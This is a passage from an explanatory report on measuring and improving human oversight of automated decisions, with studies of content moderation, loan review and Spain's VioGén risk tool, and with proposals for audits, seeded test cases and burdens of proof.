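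Another body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded, and in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. The authors work for either User Rights or a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in showing that outside review is valuable. A correct ruling does little for the user if the platform ignores it, and they report that TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms.

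The bodies' funding matters too. Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board (Tech Policy Press, 2025). Users should know about this connection, although it doesn't show that the centre favours Meta, and the centre often rules against the company.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that these disputes concern decisions the platform has stood by. A removal overturned by an outside body suggests that the platform's own count of reversals is too low, but it doesn't show how many of the appeals the platform granted were genuine. To estimate an error rate, a platform could pay a dispute body to judge a random sample of its decisions without knowing what the platform had decided.

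### Experiments on people and automated moderation

Audits measure how well moderators do under current conditions, and experiments can show what would help them do better. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) recruited 232 people online to judge whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. The participants always saw how one demographic group had labelled the conversation. The reference standard was the majority view of a much more varied group.

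Participants were right 49.8% of the time with no further help. Seeing the prediction of a language model trained for the task did not improve their accuracy (48.2%), even though that prediction was the most informative help available. Accuracy rose to 60.9% when a different model pointed out features of the conversation that the first group's label had not captured. Pointing moderators to something they can check may therefore help more than giving them a verdict. But the participants were not moderators, and their scores near 50% suggest that they found the task very hard or often disagreed with the majority.

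In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied people who report illegal posts, rather than the moderators who handle the reports. They gave 450 people in Germany a simulated feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and asked them to choose the law each illegal post broke. One group had no AI help, another saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, and a third saw AI arguments for and against several laws. For each person with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

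| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments protected people much better against the AI's mistakes, although they included a stronger case for the wrong law than for the right one. The small loss of accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance. The AI's mistakes did more damage when it suggested a closely related law than when it suggested an obviously irrelevant one.

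The second row is in effect a catch rate, and 100% minus the first row is a false override rate. By the break-even formula, people shown a single suggestion would improve on the AI's choices only if it were wrong in more than about 22% of cases, or about 20% if they were shown arguments for and against. People caught many more mistakes when they saw both sides, but they would still lower the accuracy of an AI that was right 90% of the time.

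Choosing the right law also didn't make people more restrained. When the AI suggested an overly broad offence, 92% of those who saw arguments chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw a single suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had either kind of help wrote no better reasons than people who had no AI. The researchers excluded some participants who had reported harmless posts, so we can learn little from the results about how often such reports would lead to wrongful removals.

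*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote notes about misleading posts and revised them after feedback from an AI. Another 1,354 people then rated both versions of the notes. The experiment tests how well an AI helps people write notes, rather than how well people correct an automated moderator.

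### Assigning posts at random

None of these experiments tested professional moderators on live posts. A platform could do so by randomly assigning doubtful posts to three groups. In the first, the software decides alone, for example by removing any post it rates as more than 50% likely to break the rules. In the second, a moderator decides after seeing the software's label. In the third, a moderator decides without seeing it. A blind panel would then judge a random sample from each group, including posts that stayed up.

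Comparing the first two groups shows what review adds to the software, and comparing the last two shows whether the label helps or misleads moderators. If the software is wrong about 20% of doubtful posts and review reduces this to 15%, the panel needs to judge about 900 posts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need to judge more if many of the posts came from the same accounts. Assigning whole accounts to groups would avoid treating one user's similar posts differently.

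A platform could compare accuracy without random assignment by scoring the software and the moderator on the same posts, but random assignment also lets it measure how each affects users. A post may stay visible for hours while it waits for a moderator, so a careful moderator could expose more people to abuse than faster but less accurate software. The platform should therefore count how many people saw forbidden posts and how long permitted posts were offline.

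Moderators' workload needs to stay normal during the trial. If a third of doubtful posts bypass them and they spend the spare time reading the rest more carefully, review will look better than it usually is. The trial should exclude credible threats and suspected child abuse material, where one mistake could do serious harm, and users in every group should keep their right to appeal. The DSA doesn't require a person to check most posts before removal, so a platform would face fewer legal obstacles to such a trial than a court or a hospital would.

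## Monitoring reviewers in use and acting on a bad result

A trial or an audit shows how well reviewers did in the weeks it covered. After that, the provider updates the software, experienced staff leave and queues grow, so reviewers who caught 70% of errors in March may catch 50% by December. A deployer has to keep measuring to notice the decline. It also has to decide in advance which results would make it change the oversight arrangement, because a manager who hasn't decided before seeing a bad figure can usually find a reason to wait another quarter.

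### A routine for a bank

Suppose ten loan officers review 2,000 recommendations a week from software that advises either lending or refusing. For each case, the bank logs the software's version, recommendation and confidence score, the officer's decision, and the time the officer spent on the file. If officers record a judgement before seeing the recommendation, the bank logs that too. Logging how many files the officer had already reviewed that day also helps, because it shows whether officers accept more recommendations without checking them properly in the late afternoon. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends documenting reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Doing this for a random one in 20 cases would be enough.

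The bank adds one seeded case to every 100 files, or about 260 a quarter. If the officers catch about 60% of them, the team's quarterly catch rate has a margin of error of 6 percentage points. Each officer sees about 100 seeded cases a year. Judging by the airport screeners, those are enough to form a first impression of an officer but too few to decide the officer's pay.

Seeded cases test only the errors somebody thought of, so experts also decide some real cases again without seeing the earlier answers. Each quarter they review random samples of 200 overrides and 300 recommendations that officers accepted. At five minutes a case, this takes one expert about 42 hours.

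The overrides show whether review helps. When a decision has only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. If the experts agree with 60% of the 200 sampled overrides, the true share is probably between 53% and 67%, which is enough for review to reduce errors. If correcting an error matters four times as much as creating one, review is worthwhile if more than 20% of overrides are right.

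Errors that officers let through appear only in the seeded cases and the accepted recommendations. If the experts find no errors among the 300 acceptances they check, probably fewer than 1% of accepted recommendations are wrong.

The bank writes down its responses in advance:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The override function or "stop" button fails | Suspend the software the same day |
| The override rate or average review time changes by a third within a month | Read a sample of cases within a week |
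| The catch rate falls below the figure in the risk assessment | Restrict the software's use until another safeguard covers the gap |
| Fewer than half of the audited overrides are right | Change the review arrangement |
| One group of applicants suffers clearly more errors than others | Sample that group more heavily, and check the software and the officers separately |
| The provider releases a major update | Double the number of seeded cases for a month |

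The figure of a third is arbitrary, and a bank with a year of logs could instead use the normal variation in its own figures. A change in the override rate leads only to someone reading cases, because officers may have good or bad reasons for overriding more often.

### What an outside auditor should examine

The EDPS recommends regular external audits of human oversight and lists four subjects for them. The second column suggests a test for each.

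| Subject of the audit | Possible test |
|---|---|
| How far reviewers depend on the system | Compare catch rates on quiet and busy days |
| When and how reviewers see the output | Hide the output in a random half of cases until the reviewer has recorded a judgement |
| Whether the interface is usable and the mental load bearable | Time an approval and an override, and count alerts per hour |
| Training and organisational culture | Ask reviewers which cases the system gets wrong, and check how managers treat people who override often |

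This list is good because much of it concerns the employer, which sets the workload and buys the software. But it has no pass marks, and the EDPS sees an urgent need for standard ways to measure oversight. The EDPS also suggests sampling high-risk and low-confidence cases more heavily. An auditor who does this has to weight the results, or the system will look worse than it is.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) has a similar list, including rejection rates, reasons for rejection, review time and the handling of exceptions. It warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean oversight is good, so somebody has to read individual cases as well. It also warns against judging an appeals process by the number of appeals, since some people fear the consequences of complaining.

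### What 95% agreement can mean

Spain's VioGén system shows how hard it is to interpret a single monitoring indicator. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software then assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but cannot lower it. This prevents them from wrongly reducing a woman's protection, but also from correcting a rating that is too high.

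The finding that officers leave the level unchanged in 95% of cases is usually credited to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, took the figure from a 2014 study, so it describes an older version of the system.

Two very different situations would produce it. The table uses invented numbers and leaves out ratings that are too high.

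| Per 10,000 assessments | Good tool, alert officers | Poor tool, passive officers |
|---|---|---|
| Women the tool rates too low | 500 | 2,500 |
| Of these, women whose rating officers raise | 450 | 400 |
| Correctly rated women whose rating officers raise | 50 | 100 |
| Ratings left unchanged | 9,500 (95%) | 9,500 (95%) |
| Catch rate | 90% | 16% |
| Women left with too little protection | 50 | 2,100 |

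Checking only the overrides would not reveal the difference either, because at least 80% of them are right in both columns.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a study of the real tool by its developers, which measured its "area under the curve" at between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a woman who will be attacked again than to one who won't. A coin toss would get 0.5, so the tool is useful but makes many mistakes.

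Its record on killings looks worse. Of 15 women murdered in 2014 after reporting their attacker, 14 had one of the two lowest ratings, according to a leaked document that AlgorithmWatch describes. By Eticas' figures, about 94% of active cases had those ratings in 2015, so roughly 14 of the 15 would be expected to have them even if the ratings had no relation to who was killed. Fifteen deaths are too few to establish whether the ratings predict killings, and an adviser to the system argues that it should be judged on new assaults because killings are so rare.

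The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the system rated Lobna Hemid as low risk in 2022. The police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The article also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. Cases like Hemid's show that officers accept some ratings that are far too low, but we can't calculate a catch rate from them, because cases where an officer raises a rating and the woman survives don't make the news.

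Specialists could rate a random sample of cases from the files, without seeing the tool's rating or the officer's. This would be better than following up the women, which doesn't solve the problem because a woman whose rating goes up gets more protection. If that protection prevents an attack, a good override will look needless.

A change in the figure can be more informative than its level. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied on the automatic ratings more when the pandemic increased their workload. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of the audit, officers also raise ratings less often when they feel overworked. Unless the mix of cases changed too, greater reliance is a bad sign, because a tool doesn't become more accurate when officers are busy.

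Officers also affect the rating through the interview. AlgorithmWatch describes a woman so frightened that she could report only that her husband had taken her car keys. He killed her the next day. An officer who entered exactly what she said would have given the software almost no information for assessing her risk, and the error would have begun before the software produced a rating to override.

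Spain reformed the system in 2025. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) reports that "VioGén 2" drops the lowest risk category and requires officers to record more about the woman's circumstances. Better interviews would help in both situations in the table. Sanz Gallardo also concludes from the 95% figure that oversight had become a formality. That may be true, but the figure alone can't show it. Agreement rates before and after the reform won't be comparable, because officers can no longer raise anyone out of the dropped category.

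### Review times, approvals and targets

Review times and approval counts have the same weakness. Two loan officers could look identical on a manager's screen and have opposite effects:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommendations approved | 950 | 950 |
| Average time per file | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Wrong recommendations received | 50 | 50 |
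| Wrong recommendations corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations changed | 10 | 45 |
| Errors after review | 20 | 90 |

Officer A spends 20 seconds on each of 900 clear cases and seven minutes on each of the 100 doubtful ones. Officer B spends a minute on every case. The bank would do better to approve every recommendation automatically than to employ Officer B, but only the last three rows show this. The variation in review time between cases would give the manager a hint, though some people are slow because they are careful and others because they have taken a break.

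Setting a target for overrides to prevent rubber-stamping can increase errors. Suppose a bank's software is wrong in 20 of 1,000 loan cases. A loan officer overrides it 20 times, correcting 12 errors and introducing eight, which leaves 16. The bank then requires everyone to override 5% of recommendations, or 50 in this case. The officer has already changed every recommendation that looked wrong, so the other 30 overrides have to come from recommendations that looked right. If three of those happen to correct an error, the other 27 create one, and the total rises from 16 to 40, twice as many as the software made on its own.

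People may override too much even without a target. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* explains that people's desire to contribute can lead them to spoil good decisions by an AI. But many workplaces discourage overrides. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that companies' systems penalise the person who overrides, even though the AI Act requires such a person. The safest policy is to keep override rates out of pay and promotion decisions. A manager can still use the rates to choose which cases to read.

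### Choices when review does not help

If the audit shows that reviewers add more errors than they remove, the deployer has at least seven options.

| Change | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the output until the reviewer has judged the case | Reviewers do better alone than after seeing the output | Saves little time on easy cases |
| Slow the process down or redesign the interface | Reviewers recognise the errors when they have more time or better information | Longer queues |
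| Add a second reviewer | The two reviewers make different mistakes | Cost |
| Send only some cases to people | The system's errors are mostly in cases it marks as uncertain | Confident errors reach nobody |
| Move people from single cases to audits | Errors follow patterns that show up across many cases | Individual errors take effect first |
| Automate fully | The system does better alone, and mistakes are easy to reverse | Nobody notices an unusual case |
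| Withdraw the system | Too many serious errors remain under every arrangement | Unaided people may do worse |

Asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the system's output is often the easiest change to try. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved how they worked with an algorithm. The EDPS recommends it for non-urgent tasks, partly because comparing the first answer with the final one shows how often the system changes people's minds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests showing a range instead of a single figure. A caseworker who sees "20% to 60%" has more reason to open the file than one who sees "40%".

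A redesign should also change what reviewers spend their time on. In the grading workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants preferred to check borderline marks, or the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge, rather than everything. The workshops didn't measure how many errors participants found, so a deployer should test such a change with seeded cases before relying on it.

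The EDPS notes that having a second reviewer work after the first leaves room for reflection, while having both work at the same time keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. As with biometric matches, a second reviewer who simply follows the first adds nothing.

People moved to audits do what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, where they can fix the cause of errors. A loan officer who corrects the same mistake 50 times a month has much less effect than an analyst who notices it once and has it fixed. But nobody then reviews individual cases before the decisions take effect, so in the EU the deployer may come under the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. The deployer will also need a good appeals process, with staff who have time to hear appeals.

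The choice between automating fully and withdrawing the system depends on how the system compares with people working alone. If the system is accurate and reviewers make its decisions worse, that is a reason to remove the reviewers. If the system is poor and reviewers fail to correct it, removing them would leave it running without oversight.

### Who should have to prove that oversight works

Green would put the burden of proof on the government agency before it uses the system. The agency would have to explain in a written report why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it. It would first run laboratory experiments with members of the public, because these are quick and low-risk, and then test the practitioners who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where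 city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The best argument for this is timing. Once a welfare agency has dismissed half its caseworkers and signed a five-year contract, it is unlikely to go back because its reviewers catch few errors. The agency would also have gathered that evidence from people who lost benefits in the meantime.

Laboratory tests are a weak basis for approval, though, since people behave differently at work. Green accepts that results depend on local conditions and change over time, and so wants agencies to keep monitoring overrides after approval. A harder problem is that the rule requires evidence for the algorithm but none for the officials who make the decisions now. Green points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its decision-making in other ways, but the proposal doesn't require this.

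Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, would build distrust of the overseers into the institution. Laux's 2023 article, which the EDPS summarises, sets out six principles. Organisations should justify their use of the system, rotate the people who supervise it, have several people share decisions, and keep each body's powers narrow. People affected should be able to go to court. Organisations should also be open about their oversight, including by publishing the results of tests of how well it works.

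This approach is attractive because it doesn't require unusually conscientious reviewers. If one welfare agency publishes a catch rate of 70% and another 20%, journalists and claimants' lawyers will ask the second what went wrong. But an agency that writes its own test can make it easy, so an outsider should choose the seeded cases. Rotation also removes auditors just as they get to know the system, and sharing a decision among three people helps little if all three have the same prejudice. The EDPS cites a study suggesting that Laux's approach may fail where an organisation's norms are themselves biased, and Laux accepts that the approach can't guarantee safe systems.

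The AI Act requires reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds this requirement difficult to enforce and proposes that the European standards refer to the current state of research. This would stop companies from relying on methods that research has discredited, such as a single warning on the login screen, but it would not show a particular bank how its own loan officers perform.

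### Whether a person should stay when review adds errors

Neither proposal settles what to do with reviewers who have time, training and authority but still make decisions worse. There is a good case for removing them. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that including a human reviewer made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a reviewer can increase a system's use while making it more harmful.

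Fuqua (2026), in *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, describes a randomised trial at Yale with more than 500 professionals. Stronger AI models produced better work, but the advantage disappeared after human review because reviewers often edited the strongest models' output back towards average. The trial concerned the quality of professional work, so it is a better guide to who should edit an AI's report than to who should decide on bail. It also suggests that review may reduce quality more as models improve.

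Harm caused by bad review matters as much as harm caused by bad software. In the earlier example of a system that was wrong in 2% of cases, review raised the number of errors per 10,000 decisions from 200 to 414. Anyone who wants to keep those reviewers has to justify the additional 214 errors to the people affected.

It also matters who the errors affect. The 414 errors might be spread across all kinds of applicants, while the software's 200 might all affect self-employed people with irregular incomes. Removing the reviewers would then halve the number of errors but concentrate them on one group. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also think people are too optimistic about machines in decisions about human beings, whether the machine replaces the human decision-maker or assists one. A deployer that removes reviewers should at least keep its random audits, or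 it will have no way to notice when the software gets worse.

Rights-based authors argue that accuracy should not settle the question. *The algorithmic state and the abdication of human judgement*, a legal article from 2026, calls for a "reserve of humanity" in public decisions, so that officials weigh individual circumstances and deliberate with empathy. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) uses research on attention to reach a compatible conclusion. People who watch a reliable system for errors become complacent, so designers should decide in advance which powers a person must keep. Sanz Gallardo argues that judges in particular must be able to reconstruct a case and give reasons without relying on an unexplained score.

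This view is most persuasive when the state takes something important away. A woman whom the police refuse to protect can ask an officer why, point out what the officer overlooked, and perhaps change the decision. A low average error rate does not give her that chance. Many countries keep juries without proving that they are more accurate than judges, because they value who makes the decision as well as how often it is right.

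Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that Washington State has passed a law that will require a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. Unions support such laws partly because they protect jobs. A physician can lose their licence for negligence, so patients would have someone to hold accountable, as long as the physician has time to read the file.

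That condition is the weak point of the rights-based argument. An official who signs 300 decisions a day can't explain any of them and is there mainly to take the blame. Tech Policy Press's *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that performance incentives and hierarchy can make it rational for people to rely on the system, and that they then get worse at noticing errors. Anyone who defends human review on grounds of rights therefore also needs evidence, such as how often officials can explain a decision from the file and how often they change it after hearing from the person affected.

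A welfare agency could meet many of the concerns on both sides by letting software approve benefits alone but requiring an official to make every refusal. Claimants with straightforward cases would get their money quickly, and nobody would lose benefits unless a person decided it. But officials would soon realise that they received only files the software had not approved, which amounts to a recommendation to refuse. The agency could prevent this by mixing in a random selection of files the software would have approved. The officials' decisions on those files would also show how often they refuse people who qualify.
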